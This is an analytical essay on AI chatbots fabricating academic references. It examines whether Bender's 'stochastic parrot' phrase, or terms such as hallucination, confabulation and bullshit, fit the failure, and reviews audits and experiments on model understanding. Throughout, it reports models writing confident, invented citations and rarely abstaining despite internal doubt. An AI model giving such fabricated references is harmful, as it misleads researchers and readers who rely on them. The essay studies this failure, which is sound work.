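Topaz's example of a paper to retract is a 2025 article on connecting the ureters to a piece of bowel after bladder surgery. Of its 30 references, 18 were fabricated, all of which fitted this narrow subject and named real urologists. Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that other papers already cite some of these references and that some appear in systematic reviews.

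When the audit ended in February 2026, publishers had corrected or retracted about 45 of the 2,810 flagged papers (1.6%). Many of the papers were only months old by then, and publishers may not have known about the false references. Repeating the count would show whether publishers acted after the audit came out.

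## Where "stochastic parrot" comes from and what else the failure is called

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" about twenty months before ChatGPT came out. The paper discusses the risks of building ever larger language models. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Two of her three co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's AI ethics team, and Mitchell signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

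In late 2020, Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She said she would plan to leave unless the company explained its objections, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. The company dismissed Mitchell a few months later.

### The passage in the 2021 paper

Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about the scale of language models. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million weights, and Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. The paper argues that training larger models uses a great deal of energy, that their training text is too large for anyone to document properly, and that models absorb the prejudices in that text. It then asks why people take a model's output for meaningful text.

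Bender and colleagues start with how people understand one another. A listener works out what a speaker means from the words, the situation and what they both know. Readers do the same with an author they have never met, by roughly imagining who wrote the text and what that person takes for granted. Bender and colleagues argue that a model's text has no intent to communicate behind it, because nothing in the training data involved sharing thoughts with a listener, so any coherence a reader finds comes from the reader. They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

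"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not apply this to references, but it is easy to extend to them. Someone who reads an author, a year and a title normally assumes that whoever wrote them had seen the paper. A fabricated reference is convincing largely because readers make that assumption.

"Stochastic" means random, but according to a probability distribution. Bender explained the choice of words in an interview in October 2024, which Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) published as *Unsafe AI for Education*. One of the interviewers objected that a parrot repeats things, whereas a model can produce something new. Bender replied that "stochastic" covers this, since the model parrots its training data back but not verbatim. (The 2021 paper does warn that large models can also reproduce some personal details from their training data exactly.)

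The randomness is easy to see in references. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, asked six versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for guideline papers on 25 ear, nose and throat topics, each taken from one well-cited guideline. They made each request on three consecutive days. In single sessions, ChatGPT correctly gave the source guideline for between 16% and 72% of the topics, depending on the version and the day. No version of either chatbot gave the source guideline on all three days for more than 20% of the topics.

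Bender is less happy with "parrot" than with "stochastic". She told Costello and colleagues that the metaphor works better if it comes from the verb than from the noun, because "to parrot" means to repeat without understanding, while real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. Robert Farrow, one of the interviewers, worried that the noun might lead people to credit a model with a parrot's intelligence or awareness.

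"Stochastic" explains fabricated references better than "parrot" does, because a model that repeated its training data exactly would give only references that somebody had already written, most of which are real.

### What the paper covers instead of false references

The paper's conclusion lists the risks of large models: environmental and financial costs, research effort drawn away from other approaches, stereotyping, denigration, extremist ideology and wrongful arrest. The list does not include false references. In the wrongful arrest case, Israeli police detained a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post saying "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

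Some passages come close to the subject. The paper reprints a long GPT-3 answer about Dmitry Utkin, a commander of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The answer falsely credits him with a seat in parliament, which most people today would call a hallucination. Bender and colleagues use the answer to illustrate how coherent a model's text can seem, and do not discuss whether it is true. They also mention services that write term papers automatically, but not the bibliographies such papers would need.

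The date explains much of this. Bender recalled in the interview that in 2020 most language models were components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for example, the software proposes several possible word sequences for a recording, and the language model picks those that look most like ordinary text. The information comes from the speaker. The authors thought they were "on thin ice" when they warned about models that generate text by themselves, because they doubted many people would want such text. False references became a common problem only once people started asking chatbots for information.

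One concern in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" applies directly to references from chatbots. The paper describes synthetic text as risky because it can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for it. Nobody is accountable for a chatbot's reference until somebody looks it up and takes responsibility for it.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The phrase "without any reference to meaning" draws on an argument from the year before. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They were responding to researchers and journalists who wrote that models such as BERT "understand" text.

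By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or the hand movements of a sign language. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. The intent is about something outside language, which can be physical, such as a window the speaker wants somebody to open, or abstract, such as a bank account.

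A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use it. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the listener infers the intent from the expression, knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker. Text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that these contain too little information for a learner to recover M or C.

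They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

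The octopus manages small talk well because its replies only have to sound like B. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to respond to similar messages with praise, so the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this as a meaningful reply, but only because A alone gives it a meaning.

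Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. A useful reply requires knowing how the words relate to real objects, which the octopus doesn't know. Bender and Koller gave a version of this question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give much more sensible advice, which is one reason people dispute the argument.

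Another of their thought experiments uses the programming language Java, where meaning is easier to define. The meaning of a program is a function that maps its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, but without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. It has the programs (e) but no information about what they do (i).

The octopus could also learn to write references. If A and B were historians who exchanged reading lists, it would learn that a surname comes before a year and a title, and which surnames go with which subjects. It could then send A a plausible new reference without knowing what a book is. But it would also send many correct references, because it had often intercepted them. The argument explains how a system could write a fluent false reference, but not why it gets one paper right and another wrong. Explaining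 that requires something like the singleton rate or the limits of a network's capacity.

Understanding language would not guarantee correct references. Bender and Koller warn against confusing communicative intent with truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. For example, a professor who knows what a citation is for can still misremember the year.

The argument also depends on how a model is trained. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Current chatbots have had further training with human ratings or automatic checks, and many have also learned from images, so the argument may not cover them.

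### From a technical paper to an insult

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" on Twitter. The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". By 2025 the original paper had more than 8,000 citations, and companies and products had taken their names from the phrase. In March 2025 the Computer History Museum held *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a public debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

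Bender dislikes some of what happened to the phrase. In her account, people who identified strongly with AI took it as an insult to the technology, and then people began using it to insult one another. She told Costello and colleagues that it cannot insult a language model, "because it's just a description", but that it is dehumanising to say it about a person. Her reply to Altman is that people always experience the form and meaning of language together, while a model's training data consists of sequences of letters.

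She has also said that the phrase applies to large language models that generate synthetic text, and that she never meant it as a label for all AI, according to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, a summary of her June 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. A program that reads X-rays, for example, would not be a stochastic parrot.

Even as a description, the phrase could be inaccurate, because "without any reference to meaning" is a claim about how language models work.

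The description also applies whether a model's output is true or false. On Bender's view, a model is just as much a stochastic parrot when it gives a perfect reference to Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* as when it invents a book by him. Because "stochastic parrot" names a kind of system and "hallucination" names a kind of output, somebody could consistently use both and say that a stochastic parrot has hallucinated a reference.

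### Who uses the phrase for false references

Clear examples of writers using the phrase specifically for false references are hard to find. In education, the introduction to Bender's interview describes the phrase as shorthand for a range of problems with language models' accuracy, but neither it nor the interview singles out references.

Chirag Shah and Bender argued in *Situating Search* (2022) that language models are prone to making things up because they only manipulate the form of language and were not designed to express a body of information. Writers on libraries have since used this argument to explain fabricated citations. It is essentially the octopus argument applied to search engines and chatbots.

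Medical authors mostly write "hallucination" and explain it by statistical prediction:

- ENTtoday's *ChatGPT Generated Fake References in Academic Manuscripts Is a Problem* summarises a commentary from Sultan Qaboos University in Oman. The commentary attributes "erroneous generations", or "hallucinations", to next-word prediction. Its example is a manuscript about the use of ChatGPT in healthcare, submitted to the journal *Medical Teacher*, whose citations dated from before ChatGPT existed.
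- Pastucha and colleagues, writing in January 2026, relate fabricated references to "the stochastic nature of LLMs". They use half of Bender's phrase, but their word for a totally false reference is "hallucination".
- *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (2026) explains that a model generates text that statistically resembles its training data, and does not retrieve information as a search engine does. It has "confabulated" in the title and "hallucinated" in the text.

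All of these explanations work whether or not a model understands anything. A doctor can accept that ChatGPT predicts words, and that this can produce a false reference, without deciding whether it understands those words. That may be why medical authors have had little need for the term "stochastic parrot".

### What "hallucination" implies

The names that people use for the failure carry different suggestions about what went wrong and who is responsible.

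| Name | Perception | Intent | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | False perception | None | Nobody, as with an illness |
| Confabulation | Not involved, since the fault is in memory | None, because the speaker believes it | Nobody, as with an illness |
| Fabrication or falsification | Not involved | In research ethics, deliberate, knowing or reckless | Whoever did it |
| Bullshit | Not involved | Indifference to the truth, sometimes with an attempt to hide it | The speaker, or the people behind the machine |
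| Stochastic parrot | None | None | The people who deploy the system or pass on its text |

"Hallucination" at first had a positive meaning in computing. In 2000, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published *Hallucinating Faces*, about software designed to add plausible detail that was missing from low-resolution pictures of faces. The same ability is a fault when a language model writes a bibliography.

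Bender gave Costello and colleagues three reasons for avoiding the word "hallucination". A hallucination is a false perception, and a language model does not perceive anything. Hallucinations can also be symptoms of serious mental illness, so she considers it ableist to use the word jokingly about software. The word also suggests that the model is trying to get things right and usually succeeds, when it is always producing a likely next word and any true result is, she said, "by chance".

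The last objection is partly right, since a model writes true and false references the same way. But "by chance" is too strong if it means luck, because models are more reliable on facts that appear often in their training data.

Bender has another reason to dislike any suggestion that errors are exceptions. In an August 2023 lecture, she argued that chatbots would become more dangerous if they were wrong less often, because people would trust them more. By that reasoning, authors would stop looking up the references that chatbots give them.

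Farrow pointed out in the same interview that the word can work as an excuse. A user who has received "a load of rubbish" may say that the program is only hallucinating, as if nobody had built it or chosen to rely on it.

The main argument for keeping "hallucination" is that it is already widely used. A librarian who searches for research on invented references will find far more under this word than under any other. Technical terms also often lose the associations of the everyday words they come from. OpenAI's definition of hallucinations, for example, does not mention perception. This works well enough among specialists, but a patient who hears that a chatbot hallucinates probably doesn't know the technical meaning.

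### Confabulation

In medicine, some patients with damaged memories confabulate, which means they fill a gap with something false and sincerely believe it. Supporters of the word "confabulation" think it fits a program that answers from memory better than "hallucination", which means seeing or hearing something that isn't there. It also suits the many false references that combine one real paper's authors with another's title, since confabulated memories often contain pieces of real ones.

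Several of the objections to "hallucination" also apply to "confabulation". It also names a symptom, so it could cause the same offence. It implies a mind, because a patient who confabulates believes the story. And it suggests that something unusual happens when the model is wrong, as though it otherwise recalled facts properly and only occasionally filled a gap.

The word is also too narrow for some of the failures researchers count. For example, when a model cites a document it has been given for a claim the document does not support, the error does not come from a gap in memory.

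### Fabrication and falsification

The psychiatrist Robin Emsley rejected the term "hallucination" in a 2023 article in the journal *Schizophrenia* titled *ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations – they're fabrications and falsifications*. Both of his replacement terms come from research ethics, where fabrication means making up data or results and falsification means changing or omitting them so that the record is no longer accurate. A citation to an invented paper is a fabrication, and a citation to a real paper with the wrong authors or year resembles a falsification.

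These words also have the advantage of sounding serious. An editor will probably act more quickly if told that a manuscript contains twelve fabricated references than if told that it contains some hallucinations.

Under United States federal rules, fabrication and falsification count as research misconduct only if somebody commits them intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A language model does not act in any of these ways in the ordinary sense, but a researcher who submits its references without checking them might be reckless. Resnik and Hosseini argue that hallucinated citations may constitute research misconduct, and their argument is about the researcher's conduct.

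Researchers who count references use "fabricated" more narrowly, to describe the reference and not how it came about. "Falsified" has not caught on as widely, perhaps because it more strongly suggests a culprit. Most studies call such references inaccurate or erroneous.

### Bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, proposed calling the failure "bullshit" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They took the term from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true as long as it has the right effect.

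Hicks and colleagues divide bullshit into two kinds. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, as when a student pads an essay, hoping the teacher will take the padding for knowledge. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. Whether it is hard bullshit depends on whether we can attribute something like intentions to the program, which is much more controversial.

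Unlike "hallucination" and "confabulation", "bullshit" applies to true statements as well as false ones. If a chatbot produces a reference without regard to whether the paper exists, that reference is bullshit even if every detail is accurate. This agrees with Bender's point that the model follows the same procedure whether its output is true or false, and it gives readers a reason to check references that look fine.

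Critics can reply that indifference is itself a state of mind. We would not normally say that a calculator is indifferent to arithmetic. Hicks and colleagues can answer that soft bullshit requires only the absence of concern for the truth. If ChatGPT cannot have attitudes, they are content to call it a bullshit machine.

A stronger objection is that developers base some of the rewards in later training on whether an answer is correct, so the truth affects what a model writes, at least on questions that somebody can check. This effect may be weak for references, but it casts doubt on describing every answer as totally indifferent to the truth.

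In 2025, Anna Mills and Nate Angell proposed another term, "mirage", which avoids attributing any mental state to the program. A mirage is something that a person sees, so the word places the misperception in the reader rather than the machine. Bender and colleagues also locate the coherence of a model's text in the reader. The term fits less well when an AI agent writes an invented reference straight into a bibliography file and nobody looks at it before publication.

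## Whether "stochastic parrot" describes hallucinated citations well

People who call a language model a stochastic parrot may mean quite different things. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes seven claims behind the phrase. One is that a model only follows statistics about which word comes after which. Another is that a machine cannot take responsibility for what it says, which could be true even if it never made an error. According to the essay, critics who lose the argument over one claim can move to another without admitting it.

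Some of the seven have little to do with references. Whether a chatbot has goals of its own, for example, hardly matters to someone with a false DOI. For hallucinated citations, the phrase could mean any of these:

- The model picks its words by probability.
- It writes true and false references by the same process.
- It repeats its training data.
- Nothing in it tracks whether a reference is real.
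- It has no grasp of meaning.

### A correct form that refers to nothing

The best argument for the phrase is that a reference is meant to lead a reader to a particular work, and a fabricated reference can look right even though no such work exists. The order of the names and the style of the title can be plausible, the journal can exist, and the DOI can have the publisher's real prefix. Few other errors fit the words "without any reference to meaning" so closely.

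Salvaggio (2026) goes through the 2021 passage sentence by sentence and takes a stochastic parrot to be a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability. According to the passage, a model's training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio concedes that this is easy to rebut, since much of the internet consists of people doing just that, but replies that the data hold only the surface of those exchanges, and that training on them does not make the model a participant. For example, people usually write reference lists because they have read some papers and want others to find them, but the model gets only the list.

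In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view in terms of abduction. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to an explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. A careful person then tests the explanation. They argue that a language model only appears to reason like this, because it produces plausible candidates from associations in text and does not check them against reality unless developers add another system to do so. On this view, a made-up reference is one of these unchecked candidates.

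The term "stochastic parrot" describes hallucinated citations well, but that does not show that the model lacks any grasp of meaning. The same model also cites real papers, and someone who looked only at those citations could conclude that it knows the literature. To decide between these conclusions, we need evidence about how a model produces both real and hallucinated citations.

### Probability and luck

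Chatbots usually choose their words by a weighted random draw, which explains why the same request can produce two different lists of references, but explains much less about why references are false. Developers can turn off the draw and always take the most likely token, but if the most likely ending for a DOI is wrong, the model will give the same wrong DOI every time. Floridi and colleagues also point out that the "random" steps in machine learning follow from a starting number, the seed, which a programmer can fix. Doing so makes results repeatable but doesn't make them accurate.

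Language models do produce true and false references by the same token-by-token procedure. Bender draws a stronger conclusion from this. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that correct output is "just by chance". She compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a stock answer when shaken.

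This claim, taken literally, can be tested on references. A Magic 8 Ball is no better on one subject than on another, but GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on depression and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-5.5, answering from memory, gave a real paper with a working identifier 75.8% of the time, far more often than luck could explain. With the same illustrative figures as before, 100 million real references and 10 trillion plausible false ones, a random choice would be real about once in 100,000 tries. The 10 trillion is only an assumption, but even if it were a thousand times too high, a random choice would be real only about 1% of the time.

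Bender may mean that nothing in the process aims at the truth, so any truth in the output is accidental. But accidental correctness would not be more common for famous papers. Repetition can produce correct answers without understanding. Someone who has heard a phone number in hundreds of radio adverts, for example, may be able to recite it without knowing whose it is.

A model generates every reference one token at a time, which also obscures a difference between them. Chen and colleagues' results suggested that a model recalls some papers and pieces others together.

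### Repetition and remixing

An obvious objection to "parrot" is that an invented title doesn't repeat anything. Bender answers that "stochastic" already covers this. Her co-author Margaret Mitchell gives a fuller answer, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*. She writes that training doesn't prepare a model to play back whole texts, and that the model instead parrots smaller spans, chosen because they are likely to follow what came before.

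How much this explains depends on how long the spans are. If a span can be a single word, every English sentence counts as parroting earlier ones. The claim is informative if spans are several words long, and it then fits a lot of the evidence, such as Bard's near-identical titles on tranexamic acid and the small share of outright fabrications in Naser's audit.

The essay argues that the 2021 wording describes a Markov chain, a much simpler program that picks each word according to how often it followed the previous few. One commenter disagrees, because Bender and colleagues discuss the "big steps" from such programs to modern networks. Either way, a Markov chain with a short memory could not write the false references that chatbots write, which usually stay on the user's subject throughout. If it looked back only five words, the user's request would be out of range by the time it reached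 the journal.

A table of word frequencies can't solve this by recording longer sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in the training data. A network has to treat similar contexts alike, including contexts that weren't in its training data. "Haphazardly" is therefore a poor word for how it stitches text together, because the stitching is orderly enough for false references to fool people.

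### People do it too

People have probably come closer than language models to literally parroting a false reference. In 2017 the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described a nonexistent paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", that hundreds of publications had cited. The publisher Elsevier had made it up as a formatting example for authors, and apparently some of them never deleted it from their templates.

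People also misremember references that they once knew, so an error alone is not evidence that its source lacks understanding.

The comparison with human error holds only in part. A tired professor may turn 1962 into 1963, but rarely invents a complete paper with four authors, a volume number and a DOI while believing it to be real. A person who is unsure can also normally say so when asked. References that matched no known publication existed before language models, but the audits found a steep rise after chatbots spread, so the models seem to have added to the errors people already made through carelessness.

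### Signals of what is real

Models contain some information about whether a reference is real, so the claim that nothing in them tracks this is wrong if taken literally. Their answers to questions about invented papers are less consistent than their answers about real ones, and probes can detect many incorrect citation fields from a model's hidden states.

It is less clear what these signals track. They may measure how familiar a title or name is, which usually, but not always, matches whether it is real. A false reference copied in hundreds of papers might well pass as genuine. A defender of the phrase can therefore say that the model is still responding to text, not to whether a paper exists. That is fair, but it sets a demanding standard, because a librarian's confidence that a book exists also often rests on catalogues and citations rather than on having held a copy.

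A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence much better: models have some signal about whether a citation is real but often fail to act on it. In Naboulsi's experiment, models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it and no correct citation existed. This weaker claim describes how training has taught models to use that signal, rather than what language models are, so it could stop being true if the training rewards changed.

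### Do models work with meaning at all?

The oldest well-known evidence on this question is a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of the board from its hidden states. When they changed this internal representation of the board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. So training on sequences of symbols can produce a working model of what generated them, at least in a small domain with fixed rules.

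Othello also shows why this helps so little with references. A few rules determine every legal move, so a network that represents the board can work out moves it has never seen. No rule generates the list of real papers, so a model that knew shoulder surgery, its surgeons and its journals very well would still have to memorise that a particular article's DOI ends in 051.

In *ChatGPT is no Stochastic Parrot* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas argued that the label was no longer warranted for systems like ChatGPT, but also that their reasoning was much more limited than people commonly thought.

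Sceptics answer this kind of evidence by pointing to shortcut learning, in which a model gets good scores from accidental patterns in a test. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found an example in 2019. BERT scored 77% on a test of whether it could follow an argument, only three points below the average for untrained people, but words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When the researchers balanced the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance. A high score on a test designed for people may therefore be weak evidence of how a model reached it.

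### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to design tasks on which such shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They described a made-up language in plain English, gave no examples, and asked the model to write in it. The correct output looks very different from ordinary text, so a model that relied only on familiar patterns of words should fail.

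They challenge what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, the claim that a model's behaviour depends only on which symbols tend to follow or accompany which others. They tested GPT-4o, an OLMo model, a Llama model that had only been pretrained, and a Qwen model with and without a written reasoning step. Each model answered each task 50 times.

One set of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English, with three versions of the prompt. The first asked only for a story. The second listed the rare pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echo the prompt, the second and third versions should produce similar text. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the full output.

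| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, no reasoning step | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, with reasoning step | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama, pretrained only | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen's figure is only 7.6% because its output includes its reasoning, which is in English. Without the reasoning, the figure is 62.9%. Merely listing the pairs had a detectable effect on every model, so echoing does occur, but for four of the five models the effect was far too small to explain the stories in the new language.

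In another set of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark the added verb with the ending -qw. When the prompt also included an instruction to make the added verb unrelated in meaning, every model produced pairs of verbs that were less similar to each other. The instruction contained no verbs to choose from, so the models must have used some measure of how close two meanings are.

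In the hardest tasks, the models had to translate between two invented languages. The endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in one language, but the future, past and present in the other, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. This task had about 15 such rules, and all the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. A harder version used numbers and punctuation, with no symbol shared between the prompt and the answer. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with its reasoning step had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen occasionally got the answer exactly right.

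Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong hypothesis is false and that models can form abstractions based on the meaning of an instruction. They add that this is not evidence of human-like understanding, or even of reasoning. They looked only at outputs, so they cannot identify what happened inside the models.

The result is convincing for the models that had further training, but less so for Llama. Chance could explain any excess of rare pairs in Llama's stories in the new language compared with the stories that merely listed the pairs. This weakness matters because the 2021 paper was about models like Llama, which only predict text. But people who ask for references nearly always use models with further training.

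A defender of the phrase could also reply that swapping one tense ending for another, as the experiment does, only relates symbols to other symbols, whereas Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. But the more a defender relies on this definition, the less useful the phrase is for predicting what a model will get wrong.

Mathematics raises the same issue on a larger scale. The LessWrong essay lists research mathematics as a field where models reason at the level of human experts, and in 2026 AI systems proved several long-open conjectures. A new proof is very hard to describe as stitching together old text, but it is weak evidence about references, because a DOI can't be derived step by step the way a proof can.

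Zimmerman and colleagues find that even when a model can follow a rule, its output is pulled towards text that looks familiar. They present this as a weakness of the models, but it may be their most useful finding for understanding hallucinated references. They suggest that the problem may often be poor control over which kind of plausibility determines the output, rather than missing knowledge. An example would be a model that has a faint signal that it doesn't know a paper but writes a likely-looking reference anyway.

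### Further training and search

Critics of the phrase also object that it describes only pretraining. A commenter on the LessWrong essay accepts that a pretrained model only predicts the next token, but says that this stopped being true once developers trained models further. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the 2021 paper, has a related difficulty with its claim that a model's text is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry now adjusts that text to suit an imagined reader.

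Salvaggio considers a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left, and argues that the search changes little at the level of meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. That may be right, but models with search fabricate far fewer references, which is almost all that matters to a user who wants references. If a model is equally a stochastic parrot with and without search, then being one does not determine whether its references exist.

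Some supporters of the phrase have narrowed it for this reason. Mitchell now distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems built around them, and says that the systems are not stochastic parrots. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio prefers "stochastic flocks" to "stochastic parrots" for AI agents. If a chatbot copies a record from a database, the term would then apply to the language model inside it but not to the chatbot as a whole. This distinction is sensible, and it makes the phrase most suitable for references that a model produces without looking them up.

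### Can a description be wrong?

Bender calls the phrase "just a description" in the interview she and her colleagues published. If so, it might seem that no experiment could disprove it, just as none could disprove the word "chatbot".

A description can still be false, as "a whale is a fish" is. The definition of "stochastic parrot" includes claims about how a model combines words and what it does not use when it does so. Bender also uses the phrase to support a prediction about behaviour when she tells an audience not to look for answers from a stochastic parrot because any correct ones are down to chance. Evidence about how often the answers are correct therefore bears on whether the phrase is accurate.

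Her position is much stronger on responsibility. A model cannot be embarrassed by a false reference, lose its job over one, or explain to an editor where it came from. Better accuracy would not change this. The LessWrong essay describes this version of the argument as caged and not killed, meaning that it can still be right, but it concerns a machine's social standing and so cannot establish that the machine is unable to reason. Editors who hold authors responsible for every reference have in effect accepted her point without having to decide whether models are stochastic parrots.

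### What the phrase predicts

If "stochastic parrot" is meant as an explanation and not just a name, it should make predictions. The table compares it with the two main theoretical accounts. "Rare facts" covers both the singleton bound and the idea that a network lacks the capacity to store every title.

| Finding | Stochastic parrot | Rare facts | Tests that reward guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fabricated references on less-studied subjects | Expected | Expected, with a formula for some cases | No prediction |
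| False references resemble real ones and suit the subject | Expected | No prediction | No prediction |
| Models carry signals that a reference is doubtful | Unexpected, on a strict reading | No prediction | Needed, if models are to abstain well |
| Credit for "I don't know" reduces wrong answers (tested mainly in mathematics) | No prediction | No prediction | Expected |

The higher rates of hallucinated citations on obscure subjects fit both the phrase "stochastic parrot" and the account based on rare facts. People often mention these rates first in support of the phrase, since a system that learns from word statistics should do worse where it has fewer words to learn from. The account based on rare facts predicts the same pattern without any claim about meaning, and it can sometimes predict the number of errors. A student who understood every paper but had read few on an obscure subject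 would also make more errors there.

The phrase does better at describing what false references look like. The singleton bound sets a minimum number of errors but doesn't predict their content. Someone who thinks of a model as remixing its data would expect false references to contain real journals, titles close to existing ones, and names that often appear near the subject. Researchers find this pattern, including that real people named in hallucinated citations have published more than those named in comparable real ones. "Confabulation" suggests something similar, but it doesn't explain why prominent names come up so often.

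The term's success here comes entirely from the idea that models recombine text according to probability. The phrase "without any reference to meaning" doesn't help predict hallucinated citations, because a model that understood what papers are about would also fill a gap with a suitable journal and a well-known name.

Researchers could distinguish between these ideas by testing a model on pairs of scientists who are often mentioned together but have never written a paper together, such as two rivals. The model's training data would need to be searchable, so that researchers could match each pair with real co-authors whose names appear together equally often. If the model attributed joint papers to the rivals as often as to the co-authors, simple word association would explain its errors well. If it did so less often for the rivals, it would have to be using something more specific than which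 names appear together.
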